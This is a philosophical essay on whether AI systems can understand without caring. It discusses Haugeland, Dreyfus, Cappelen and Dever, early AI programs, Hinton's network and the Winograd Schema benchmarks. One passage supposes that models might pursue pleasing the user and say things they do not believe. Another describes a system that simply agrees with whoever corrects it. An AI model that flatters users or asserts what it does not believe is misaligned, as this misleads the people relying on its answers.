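Haugeland's later essay collection, *Having Thought* (1998), addresses a problem that *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* sets out. If we can think about things that exist independently of us, we must be able to get them wrong, even all of us together, and many theories of thought have trouble explaining how. Haugeland answered that people hold themselves to standards for what can count as a thing of a certain kind, and take responsibility when something seems to violate those standards.

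Chess illustrates Haugeland's point. As Lemelin notes, a piece's shape and material do not make it a bishop. A bottle cap can be one if the players follow the rules. Suppose a player who has not promoted a pawn notices that both her bishops are on white squares, which can't happen in a legal game. If she cares about the game, she goes back over the moves to find out whether she misread the board or somebody moved a piece wrongly. If she shrugs and plays on, she has stopped treating the pieces as bishops. Scientists face the same demand when they get an impossible measurement. They check their instruments, and if impossible results keep coming, they may have to give up a theory on which they have built their careers. Haugeland connected this with Heidegger's discussion of death, which he took to be about the possible collapse of a whole way of life.

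"Giving a damn" now covers caring whether what one says is true, as well as embarrassment. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) describe what looks like a modest example. If ChatGPT attributes *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell and a user points out that Gareth Evans wrote it, ChatGPT acknowledges the mistake, thanks the user and updates its answer. But a system that agreed with whoever spoke last would do the same. A better test would be to "correct" a true statement with a false one, since a speaker who is guided by the facts should reject the correction. Even that would not satisfy Haugeland, who thinks the speaker's reason for rejecting it also matters. A model might reject it because its training favoured true answers, without having anything at stake.

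### Care as one component or as a condition of all the others

The 1979 essay reads like a list of four levels, with caring at the top. Lemelin thinks this is a mistake, and explains why using a contrast adapted from the philosopher Matthew Boyle. In Boyle's discussion of human reason, an additive theory holds that people perceive and want things much as other animals do, and also have reason. A transformative theory holds that having reason changes what perceiving and wanting are.

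Many views about AI are additive in this sense. Some people expect understanding to come from larger networks and more data, others from extra modules such as vision, and others from steady progress on benchmarks. Lemelin also counts as additive those sceptics who think a machine could be just like one that understands except that it lacks a special ingredient. He argues that care is not such an ingredient. On his reading, the holism of intentional interpretation, common-sense holism and situation holism are aspects of a single structure, which Heidegger called care, and none of them amounts to understanding without care. He also argues that care is fundamentally a matter of time, which is easiest to see in someone who has a future she could lose and a past she has to answer for.

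The two views disagree about whether a machine can understand the raincoat sentence. If care is an addition, a machine can understand why the coat is in the bathtub and still miss the point of the rat story. If care is transformative, it understands neither. A human reader knows what a wet floor means to someone who has to live with it, and on this view her knowledge that coats drip is part of that concern.

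Lemelin's interpretation makes Haugeland's claim much stronger but removes some of its support. The rat story was persuasive because understanding it seemed to require caring, while understanding the raincoat sentence did not. If understanding any sentence requires caring, that contrast is no longer evidence, and the argument depends on the general account of care. Extending the argument from people to machines also leaves a gap. If care transforms everything people do with language, a system that doesn't care would not understand as people do, but it might still understand in some other way, just as a transformative theory of human perception does not imply that dogs can't see.

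Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, try to derive a prediction from a similar idea. They argue that models produce fluent falsehoods because nothing like care, mood or a lived sense of time constrains what they write. In their leading example, a prompt asserts that Aristotle learned important lessons from Galileo, who was born almost 1,900 years after Aristotle died, and asks how this influenced his philosophy. A model may accept the premise and invent an answer. They concede that the latest models are less likely to make this mistake, but attribute the improvement to later training and retrieval tools, which they say hide the underlying flaw. If they treat errors as evidence that models lack care and explain correct answers as the result of hiding that lack, it is hard to see what result would count against the theory. They also stress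 that a model can't decline to continue a text. That is true, but a model can continue the text with a correction, such as "Aristotle died long before Galileo was born."

### Words left behind by people who cared

How could a system produce the language of people who care without caring itself? In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* (2023), Durt, Froese and Fuchs describe giving GPT-3 a question from a Covid survey asking whether people had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. GPT-3 replied in the first person about feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. Most readers would have taken the reply for a participant's answer, although GPT-3 had not lived through a pandemic.

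Durt and colleagues start their explanation with how people speak. A speaker often begins with only a vague sense of where her sentence is going. What she has already said limits how she can go on, and the next words come to her from habit, without a search through a mental dictionary. They come partly from patterns that earlier speakers have left in the language, such as stock phrases and typical sequences of words, which she rearranges. Durt and colleagues emphasise that people's actual speech and the system of signs and rules, which the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure called *parole* and *langue*, shape each other. When people write, some of the patterns in their speech end up in the text, and a language model can extract and recombine them. The experience behind the words helped form these patterns, but the model can use them without having that experience.

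Durt and colleagues accept that language models seem to know, in a pragmatic sense, which facts are relevant in many situations, but they deny that the models understand. They can hold both views because they reject Dreyfus's assumption that humanlike performance requires understanding. Dreyfus concluded from this assumption that machines without understanding would fail. People who credit models with understanding often share the assumption, and infer the understanding from the performance.

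Their account explains what models write without assuming that the models care about anything. This removes one reason for attributing care to them, but it doesn't prove that they lack care or understanding. People also pick up patterns from other speakers, and we don't conclude from this that they don't understand what they say.

Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, gives another argument that language models don't understand words. He uses "co-text" for the text that surrounds a word and "context" for everything that bears on its meaning, including the situation and what the people in it are doing. "This is a very insightful paper" may be sincere praise or cutting sarcasm, and which it is may depend on something nobody wrote down. He argues that language models have only co-text to work with, and that even a video reaches them as a sequence of symbols.

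The computer scientist Christopher Manning argued that the text around a word is enough for some understanding of it. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai grasps part of the word's meaning on learning that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Manning concluded that language models learn meanings too, because they learn networks of connections between words. Durt replies that the definition helps people only because they already understand "Indian" and "oboe", and that they learned their first words in situations that meant something to them before they could speak. Someone who had only the relations between the symbols would be like the learner with nothing but a dictionary.

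Durt therefore prefers to ask how far calculations with co-text can make up for missing context. He thinks they can go remarkably far, because people wrote the training texts in real contexts and for real purposes. The rat story supports him. The reader was not on the campus that day, so nearly everything she knows about the incident is also co-text. She has the same words as the model, and she adds her own experience of embarrassment.

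The claim that models understand nothing is harder to establish. Durt relies on our judgement that a person who shuffles meaningless symbols, much like the man in Searle's Chinese Room, does not understand them. That judgement is correct, but the person corresponds to one part of the machine, and the question is about the whole system. Whether the system's internal states can be about shehnais depends on theories of grounding, which try to explain what connects a word or state to a thing in the world.

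### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever use holism to reach the opposite conclusion to Haugeland. They start from what they regard as a plain observation, that when ChatGPT is asked for the capital of France, it understands the question and correctly answers that it is Paris. They then rely on connections between mental capacities. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever it knows it also believes. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals can reason. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They don't insist that any of these connections is a necessary truth, only that each step is reasonable unless there is strong evidence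 against it.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever call the usual form of objection a "Game of Lacks", in which the critic names something that models lack and says that understanding, belief or assertion requires it. One of their examples, which is close to Haugeland's later view, is Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's 2023 argument that only a system that others can sanction can assert anything. On their account, a sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it, and nothing is good or bad for a language model because it has no interests. Haugeland's version would be that models can't understand because they don't care about anything.

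Cappelen and Dever have two ways of answering. One is to deny that what models are said to lack is necessary. They often do this by pointing to people, since any proposed requirement for thought or language must fit the whole range of human beings who think and speak. Against the claim that desire requires pleasure, they give the example of Josh, who wants to run another 50k race but takes no pleasure in the thought of having done so.

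Cappelen and Dever's other answer is to accept that understanding requires caring and argue that models do care. They can argue that ChatGPT understands and so cares, while Haugeland can argue that computers don't care and so don't understand. Which of them is right depends on whether we have better evidence that ChatGPT understands or that it doesn't care. Similarly, suppose we have good evidence that Smith shot Jones, and somebody objects that the murderer must own a gun. If Smith has signed a confession, and our only reason to think he has no gun is that most people in the area don't, we should conclude that he has one. If the evidence against him is weak and a careful search has turned up no gun, we should reconsider whether he did it.

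When a person follows the rat story, we have good reason to think she has been embarrassed herself. When a model answers questions about the story, Durt and colleagues offer another explanation, that it is recombining patterns, so the same answers are weaker evidence of any capacity for embarrassment. Cappelen and Dever would warn against assuming that one explanation excludes the other. They imagine someone who proves theorems by making chalk marks and watching how his audience reacts. He uses the reactions so subtly that he can prove lemmas and build on them, and they say that at some point he is a mathematician. Recombining patterns might also be a way of understanding.

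This is plausible for abilities such as proving theorems or answering questions about France, but less plausible for care, since an actor can show every outward sign of shame without feeling any. If understanding "Paris" is mainly an ability, Cappelen and Dever have a good case that a model understands it, but they can't extend the result to caring merely by adding another link to the network.

### Whether models want anything

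Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), check whether language models satisfy existing theories of belief and desire. According to one of these, by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A roofer who wants the house to stay dry buys felt, fixes battens and climbs back up when a tile slips. We say he wants this because these different actions all serve the same end.

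Some models behave similarly. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other player refuses. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder. Coding agents provide more impressive evidence. They break a large task into smaller ones, write the code, test it and change their plans when something fails.

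But Goldstein and Levinstein also find reasons for doubt. Users set the agents' goals, the agents often keep no memory between sessions, and their training may have produced only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change of wording makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to tell what the model was trying to achieve. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own desires, such as winning at chess or writing a good poem. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and models sometimes say things they don't believe. The two philosophers leave the question open and call for more research into how stable the behaviour is.

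The missing memory is partly a product design choice, since developers can let an agent keep notes. The fact that the goals come from somebody else also proves little. A roofer gets his goals from customers, although he has his own reasons for taking the job. Instability is a more serious problem, because if a system pursues nothing consistently, there is no obvious candidate for what it cares about.

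Even a stable desire in Stalnaker's sense would not amount to the caring that Haugeland thought understanding requires. A coding agent may keep working until every test passes and be no worse off if one fails. The farmer in Aesop's fable was disposed to keep his son alive, but his grief is more than the frustration of that disposition. Care is harder to find if each conversation is a separate agent. An agent that exists for a single game of chess might want to win it, but would have hardly any past for it to feel ashamed of.

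Haugeland's argument does not rule out a machine that cares. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) draws on Heidegger and Haugeland to suggest how one might eventually build models that give a damn. The Lancaster notes draw a similar conclusion from Haugeland's 1979 essay, that computers would need a sense of self to speak a natural language.

### Electrons, hammers and shame

Even if current models don't care about anything, they may still understand some words. A student who finds physics boring can understand "electron". She needs to know that electrons have a negative charge, are much lighter than protons and carry the current in a wire, and textbooks state all of this. Haugeland's 1979 argument gives no reason to think she must also be capable of embarrassment. In his later work, care is necessary, because somebody has to care whether a track in a detector really came from an electron.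 But not every speaker has to. The student relies on physicists to do it, and perhaps a model can too. However, she could take on that responsibility herself if she became a physicist, and it hasn't yet been shown that a model could.

The word "hammer" depends more closely on human purposes, through what Heidegger called significance. A speaker can understand a word without sharing the purposes it involves, as a pacifist can understand "bayonet", but she still has purposes of her own. Human examples cannot settle whether a being with no needs could learn what hammers are for, because everyone we know to have learned it has had needs.

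Existential holism is most convincing for "shame". Knowing the word involves recognising when people are likely to be ashamed and expecting them to hide, apologise or make excuses. A language model could learn all this from text, and experiments on emotion concepts inside models can test whether it uses an internal representation of shame to make these predictions. A person who has felt shame also knows what it is to have her own standing at risk, which a being with no sense of itself can't know. It is therefore reasonable to say that such a being would understand "shame" only in part. Durt similarly argues, using the word "shehnai", that people usually grasp only part of a word's meaning and can still use the word correctly.

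Haugeland's examples were stories, though, and a list of words that require care would not capture his point. No noun in the rat story is about embarrassment. Understanding "He put down the hammer" normally requires only knowing what hammers are and what it is to put something down. But if a roofer has just ruined a week's work in front of the whole crew, the same sentence may describe a man too ashamed to go on.

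## What earlier programs showed about the background

If the empirical claim is true, systems without the background will fail. AI researchers have been building such systems since the 1950s, and Dreyfus followed their work closely. A failure supports him only if the missing background caused it. A program might also fail because computers were slow, money ran out or nobody had found the right method, so it matters exactly where each program failed.

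### SHRDLU and the blocks world

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, then at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that answered questions and obeyed commands in English about a simulated world of blocks, pyramids and balls. Gracilla (1993), in *Two Approaches to Artificial Intelligence*, gives the examples of SHRDLU telling a user whether a block can support a pyramid and obeying a command to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. To obey that command, SHRDLU had to take "it" to mean the taller block, although the grammar would also allow the block already being held. Haugeland's sentence about the raincoat and the bathtub poses the same difficulty, but SHRDLU's world contained very few things that a pronoun could refer to.

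SHRDLU did much worse with the word "own". Its only test of ownership was whether an object carried the tag "owned". Herbert Simon, a pioneer of this style of AI, concluded that SHRDLU knew what it owned but did not understand what owning something is. A roofer who borrows a workmate's hammer knows that he should ask first, give it back and replace it if he loses it. Winograd could have added rules for lending and losing things, but these would have involved promises, money and forgetfulness, which don't exist in a world of blocks.

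Researchers at MIT called such small domains micro-worlds, and hoped to make them gradually more realistic and then combine them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that this could not work, because a micro-world is only a set of interrelated facts, while a world in Heidegger's sense also includes purposes, skills and practices. The world of business or the theatre makes sense only to people who already share ordinary human concerns, so researchers would need to start with the everyday world instead of building these worlds separately and joining them later.

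For a table of blocks, a programmer can define "near" as a certain distance. Sharkey (2023), in *Dreyfus on AI*, recalls Dreyfus's example "Stay near me", which may mean pressing up against the speaker if she is talking to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away if she is talking to a fellow astronaut on the moon. Adding more blocks to the table would not help anyone find a definition that covers both cases.

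Other programs of the period also depended on a well-chosen domain. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT solved algebra problems stated in English by cutting the sentences at words such as "times" and "equals", replacing the pieces with *x* and *y*, and setting up equations. Sharkey explains that this worked because the pieces of an algebra problem, unlike those of an ordinary conversation, reliably form equations with a solution.

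From about 1975, researchers tried to supply the common sense that micro-worlds had left out. Roger Schank wrote "scripts", which list the usual sequence of events in a familiar setting. If John goes to a restaurant, orders coq au vin, pays and leaves, a program with a restaurant script can infer the unstated fact that he ate the chicken. But Schank and his co-author Robert Abelson stated that scripts could not handle totally novel situations. Dreyfus's regress objection to Minsky's frames also applied to scripts, because a program must recognise which script fits the situation.

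By 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus judged that the problem of common sense had blocked all progress in theoretical AI for a decade. Simon had predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But his missed deadline shows mainly that he was too optimistic, and not everyone in the field had been. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, recalled that the research programme on common sense he proposed in 1958 had seemed difficult to him even then, so he had always thought AI was likely to be a hard scientific problem. If he was right, slow progress was to be expected whether or not Dreyfus's diagnosis was correct.

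How the programs failed is better evidence than how long the work took. They did well when a programmer had settled in advance what could be relevant, and failed outside those limits. Dreyfus's argument predicts this pattern. A shortage of computing power explains it less well, because a faster SHRDLU would still have had only a tag for "owned".

### Robots without a model of the world

One response was to do without stored descriptions. In 1986 Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, criticised robots that planned their movements from an internal model of their surroundings. Such a robot faces the frame problem whenever somebody moves a chair. Brooks's robots kept checking their sensors and had no internal description that could go out of date. His slogan was that the best model of the world is the world itself. Dreyfus, who gives this account, had written something very similar in 1972, although Brooks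 denied that Heidegger had influenced him.

Dreyfus called this an important advance but not a solution. The robots, which he compared to ants, responded only to a small, fixed set of features that their sensors could pick up. Brooks had put off the question of learning, so nothing that happened to a robot could change what mattered to its behaviour.

In the 1990s Brooks and Dennett, Dreyfus's long-standing opponent, began a much more ambitious project, a humanoid robot called Cog that was supposed to speak, handle objects using vision, and protect and explore itself. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the project had lacked graduate students and that progress had been slower than expected but real. Dreyfus replied that if there had been progress, the students would have stayed or others would have continued the work. He saw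 here the old mistake of assuming that any first success is a step towards the final goal. His brother Stuart had compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the moon.

Students leave projects for many reasons, so Cog's failure is weak evidence about what a robot needs. Brooks was more cautious than Dennett, and wondered whether artificial systems completely lacked some necessary aspect of how the parts of living things interact.

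Philip Agre and David Chapman drew openly on Heidegger in their program Pengi, which controlled the player in the computer game Pengo. In the game, the player and penguins kick deadly blocks of ice at each other. A conventional program might have given every block a name and a position. Pengi used what Agre called deictic representations, which pick out whatever currently has a certain role for the player, such as the block that is close enough to kick. Different blocks fill this role at different times, and Pengi treated them all alike. Agre compared this roughly to Heidegger's distinction between equipment in use and objects merely observed. Rereading Agre's book helped Dreyfus revise his view of readiness-to-hand.

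But Agre and Chapman had chosen the roles and the responses beforehand. When a block came close, a rule made the player kick it. Pengi learned nothing from one game to the next, and nothing new could become relevant to it. Dreyfus concluded that Agre, like Brooks, had avoided the frame problem by putting his agent in a world where what matters never changes. He added that Agre had never claimed to be making progress towards building a human being.

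Unlike SHRDLU, Brooks's robots had bodies and moved around among real objects, but they did not acquire common sense. A body and a world to move in are therefore not enough for common sense. On Dreyfus's own account, the robots lacked a way for experience to change what they responded to.

### Freeman's account of learning in the brain

Dreyfus thought that Freeman's work on the rabbit's olfactory bulb might explain how experience does this. Freeman described the bulb's possible states of activity as a landscape with hollows. A ball that starts anywhere in a hollow rolls to the bottom, and activity in the bulb settles in a similar way. The bottom of each hollow is called an attractor, and the states that lead to it are its basin of attraction.

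A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds a carrot. The connections between neurons that were active together then strengthen, by an amount that depends on how well the carrot satisfied the rabbit's need, and this creates a new basin. The next time the hungry rabbit smells a carrot, its brain activity settles into that basin, and the rabbit is ready to eat. Dreyfus stressed that the brain does not first build a description of the situation and then infer what to do. Freeman also thought that the whole landscape collapses and forms again with every sniff. For Dreyfus, this suggested how an animal could switch its attention when something at the edge of its situation became important.

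Freeman had programmed a model of this, but Dreyfus doesn't report that the program could do anything in the everyday world. Freeman also did not claim to know in detail how stronger connections produce an attractor, and his theory did not explain how a rabbit that recognises a carrot as food gets to it. To explain that, Dreyfus added temporal-difference reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to move and how to predict the final reward. If the predicted reward suddenly falls because the carrot is out of reach, the rabbit tries something else.

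A computer can use that method too, but it has no hunger for a carrot to satisfy. In reinforcement learning for language models, a score takes the place of the satisfied need, and developers choose how to calculate it.

### Hinton's family-relationships network

Nearly twenty years before he endorsed Freeman's model, Dreyfus and his brother wrote about artificial neural networks in the winter 1988 issue of *Daedalus*. Much of their paper explains why AI researchers had neglected these networks. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed perceptrons, which learned to classify patterns by adjusting their connections. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that perceptrons with only one layer could not compute certain simple properties without an absurdly large number of components. One such property was whether the number of points turned on in an image was odd or even. Minsky and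 Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to more layers was "sterile", but most people in AI concluded that the whole approach was dead.

Papert conceded in his essay *One AI or Many?* that he and Minsky had demonstrated much less. The long neglect of neural networks is therefore little evidence about what they could do.

Researchers returned to neural networks in the 1980s, when they learned to train hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described the training procedure, back-propagation, in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Hinton (1986) used it to train the network that the Dreyfuses discuss, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*.

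Geoffrey Hinton drew up two family trees with identical structures, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. The trees yield 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer", using twelve relationships such as "father", "wife" and "aunt". Hinton's network received a person and a relationship, and had to produce everyone who completed the fact. Its input had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. When the network had to name Colin's aunts, the units for Colin and "aunt" were on and all the others were off. Nothing in this input indicated that Colin was English or young, or that he had anything in common with his sister Charlotte.

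The 24 person units fed into six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units fed into another six. Both groups fed into a central layer of twelve, which led through six more hidden units to 24 output units, again one for each person. Each unit *j* above the input added up the activities *y* of the units below it, multiplied by the weights *w*, and converted the total into an activity between 0 and 1:

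xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢwⱼᵢ, yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ)).

A total of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88 and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. The training reduced an error that, in its basic form, is

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²,

where *d* is the desired activity of an output unit, and the sum covers all output units and all training examples. Back-propagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect E, starting from the output and working backwards, and then moves each weight in the direction that lowers it.

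Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 passes. He then examined the weights from the 24 people to the first six hidden units. One unit mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None encoded the person's sex, probably because none of the questions depended on it. A word like "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer, which one of the six relationship units encoded.

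These features make it much easier to work out who Colin's aunts are. His aunts must be English, female and one generation above him, which leaves Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer, and Victoria is his mother. Hinton never specified that people belong to generations. The network learned the generation feature because it helped to predict the facts.

In one run, the network got all four of the facts he had held back right, and in another, which began with different random weights, it got three. It could not have relied on which people usually occur together, because its training had never paired the person in the question with the right answer. It also had a slight tendency to activate the corresponding person in the other family, which suggests that it used the structure the two trees share.

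Four questions make a very small test, but the result is relevant to meaning holism. The network learned only from relations between symbols, yet it acquired something that works like the concept of a generation. Hinton was careful about what to call this, preferring to list the people for whom a unit was active and so avoid "awkward questions about whether the network really understands" what "old" means. The network could place Colin in the youngest generation, but it had no information about ageing or about why a person might value having an aunt.

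### What the hidden units stood for

Dreyfus and Dreyfus doubted that Hinton had found the everyday features of family life inside the network. They wrote that most of the units could not be interpreted as such features, and that the others corresponded only roughly to generation or nationality, since their activity also varied with other features. They added that Hinton had chosen a domain that people already organise by these features. They also cited calculations with his model in which the network, from some random starting weights, learned the facts without any obvious use of everyday features.

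This last result suggests that a network can give the right answers without dividing up the domain as people do. But a feature may be spread over several units, so looking at units one at a time can miss it.

The Dreyfuses then considered the reply that one can always describe a hidden unit as detecting whichever inputs switch it on. If a unit in Hinton's network were active for Colin, Sophia and Pierro, it would detect the property of being one of those three. Units in the next layer would detect combinations of such properties, and so on. The Dreyfuses agreed that every trained network of a simple layered type has these "highly abstract features", but denied that the features amount to a theory of the domain. If the network learned one more fact that it had got wrong, the interpretation of at least some units would have to change, so those units had not stood for fixed features of the domain.

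That is true of features defined by an exact list of inputs, but it doesn't show that hidden units lose their interpretations whenever the network learns a new fact. The new fact must change the response of some output unit, but the hidden units could keep their old interpretations if only the last layer of weights changed. Even when training alters all the weights, as back-propagation usually does, a unit that encoded generation may still encode it afterwards. Hinton compared the process to science, where researchers group substances as acids or salts, state laws about them and use the exceptions to refine the definitions. Chemists have revised their definition of an acid, but that doesn't show that the earlier one picked out nothing real. Researchers can now investigate how stable and important such features are in language models by intervening on activations.

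### What counts as a reasonable generalisation

The Dreyfuses also argued that there are always several ways to generalise from the same examples to new cases. Sharkey describes a later example of Dreyfus's, a network that learned to tell mines from rocks on the sea bed. A new object might resemble a known mine in size, shape or material. If the network classifies a boulder as a mine, one can say either that it failed to generalise or that it was using a different similarity all along.

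A designer can prevent this by building a network that can generalise only in certain ways. Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that such a network has only the intelligence its designer built into it for that context, and lacks the common sense to adapt to others. This objection partly applies to Hinton's network, because its only possible answers were the 24 people and the rules of kinship determined which were right.

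Their positive proposals are tentative. They wrote that a network may need to share the brain's size, architecture and initial connections to generalise as people do. They require human needs and a humanlike body only of a network that is to learn humanlike associations from its own experience, not of one whose trainer specifies them.

They did not give enough support for even this limited demand. People's needs explain how they come to find some responses appropriate, but another system might reach the same judgements in another way. A nurse who has never had a migraine can learn that a patient with one will want the curtains closed, although she, like the pacifist who understands "bayonet", has needs of her own.

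### Hand-written rules and a moving standard

The record supports Dreyfus against Minsky and Simon. Able, well-funded researchers tried for about two decades to write out common sense, and their programs worked only within narrow limits. This is strong evidence that the method was bad, though it does not prove that no set of rules could ever work.

SHRDLU's failure is much weaker evidence that a system needs human concerns. SHRDLU had no needs or body, but it also did not learn from large numbers of examples, so its failure can't show which of these mattered. Hinton's network did learn, also without needs or a body, and it succeeded, but its task was too small to settle the question.

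The Dreyfuses thought the success of neural networks might vindicate Heidegger, but it could also count against them. If a network with no needs came to generalise as people do, it would support Heidegger's view that everyday competence does not rest on a theory, but refute the Dreyfuses' claim about needs and bodies.

Gracilla, who wrote his paper as an undergraduate, thought Dreyfus had changed his argument. Gracilla accepted the case against hand-written rules but pointed out that it does not apply to networks, which have no such rules. Dreyfus then argued that people are "much more holistic" than networks, and that the smallest unit one can study may be a whole organism in a whole culture. Gracilla objected that this seems to mean only human beings can be intelligent. Even if nobody can build up a world out of meaningless elements, he argued, it does not follow that understanding depends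 on the entire human culture.

The charge is partly unfair. Dreyfus was already demanding a body and needs before networks came along. Sharkey finds this demand in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, first published in 1972 as *What Computers Can't Do*, where Dreyfus objected that computers have no bodies, are not in situations and do not need anything. He also did not define intelligence as exclusively human. Sharkey reads him as seeing no obstacle in principle to modelling the human brain and body, although Dreyfus thought nobody would manage it in practice.

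But the demand did change from one explanation of SHRDLU's failures, which everyone could see, into a forecast of failures that had not yet happened in neural networks. Because the Dreyfuses did not name a task at which a network without human needs would fail, they could answer any success by asking for a still more human kind of common sense. A fair test would use everyday situations whose relevant features nobody had listed in advance, such as the jockey's quarrel with the owner before a race, and would specify beforehand what counts as a sensible response.

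## How language models perform where everyday background is needed

Translators often need to know things that a text leaves out, so machine translation was an early test of everyday background knowledge. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) used one short sentence to argue that no machine would pass this test in the foreseeable future.

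### A box in a pen

In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, a translator into French has to choose between them, and any competent reader chooses the playpen without hesitating. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do this, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example. Readers rely on knowing the relative sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens, which the dictionaries and programs of the time did not supply.

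His colleagues usually replied that somebody could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts as they need them rather than storing them all, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances. Dreyfus's relevance problem is very similar.

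Bar-Hillel was also attacking an idea from Warren Weaver's 1949 memorandum, which had helped to start the field. Weaver thought a translator who could see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word could always tell what it meant. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, but that Weaver had no right to assume it of machines.

Language models work much as Weaver imagined, and they translate well. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, compare successive methods on "He saw her duck", followed by a sentence in which she is afraid of being hit by a football. A program that applies hand-written rules to one sentence at a time may take "duck" to mean the bird, while a statistical program may take it to mean the movement, because "football" is nearby. These examples are illustrations, not test results. The researchers conclude from the general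 quality of current translation that it calls Dreyfus's criticisms into question, "at least from a purely behaviourist perspective".

A system can also use nearby words to get the right answer without the relevant background knowledge. In the story about John, a system with no information about sizes could still choose the playpen because of the word "toy". Bar-Hillel supplied a harder test with the sentences "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". They contain the same words, so a program that considers only which words are present must give "pen" the same meaning in both and will get one wrong.

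### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a general test of common sense based on pairs of nearly identical sentences. He named it after Winograd, who had published the original example in 1972 (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, 2022). Winograd's first sentence is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The second replaces "feared" with "advocated".

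In the first sentence "they" refers to the councilmen, and in the second it refers to the demonstrators. Readers presumably know that a council might refuse a permit because it fears violence, or because the people asking for the permit advocate it. The grammar is the same in both sentences. Any clue that does not depend on the changed word points to the same group both times, so it gives the wrong answer for one of the sentences. A program that always chose the nearer noun, for example, would score 50%.

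Levesque also excluded pairs in which the changed word alone gives away the answer. If a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can choose the racing car just because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

The challenge looked very hard at first. At its only contest, in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% of the sixty preliminary pronoun problems right. By the end of 2019, a language model with extra training on similar problems had scored 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences. People had scored about 92% on 143 of those sentences.

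Ernest Davis had written most of the sentences. He, Kocijan and their co-authors concluded that they had been wrong to assume that resolving these pronouns required common sense, not that machines now had it. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email that the challenge would attract clever techniques for solving this one type of problem, and Davis and his co-authors concede that he was right.

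### Flaws in the test sentences

Some of the sentences were easier than Levesque intended. Researchers found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273. In one of these, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove trees, so a program can choose correctly without using any information about the crash.

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to make a larger and harder test. They paid people online to write sentence pairs and got about 44,000 usable problems. They then trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations and removed the problems that the classifiers solved too reliably. One rejected pair was about a monkey that enjoyed some balls and took no interest in some blocks. The reason was that he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other.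 The classifiers could match the pleasant word with the thing the monkey liked. It is debatable whether this is cheating, since a person also relies on the fact that monkeys play with what excites them. About 12,000 problems survived the filter. People got 94% of the problems right and the best model of 2019 got 79.1%, though a later system reached 91.2%.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, measured how much such flaws contributed to a model's score. They gave the model credit only if it got both sentences of a pair right, which lowered its score on Levesque's challenge from 89.7% to 79.4%. They then deleted the two candidate answers, so that a sentence about a trophy and a suitcase became "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Nobody could solve this by picturing the situation. The model still got both versions right in 40% of the pairs, compared with 25%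 for guessing. So the sentences contained usable clues, but these do not explain all of the 79.4%.

Elazar and colleagues also tested models that had no special training on such problems. The best of these scored 20.8% on the WinoGrande pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the trained models had learned most of what looked like common sense from the practice problems. This conclusion was fair for the models they tested, which were small and date from 2018 and 2019. GPT-3 got 88% of Levesque's sentences right with at most a few dozen examples, although Elazar and colleagues point out that some of the sentences were in its training data.

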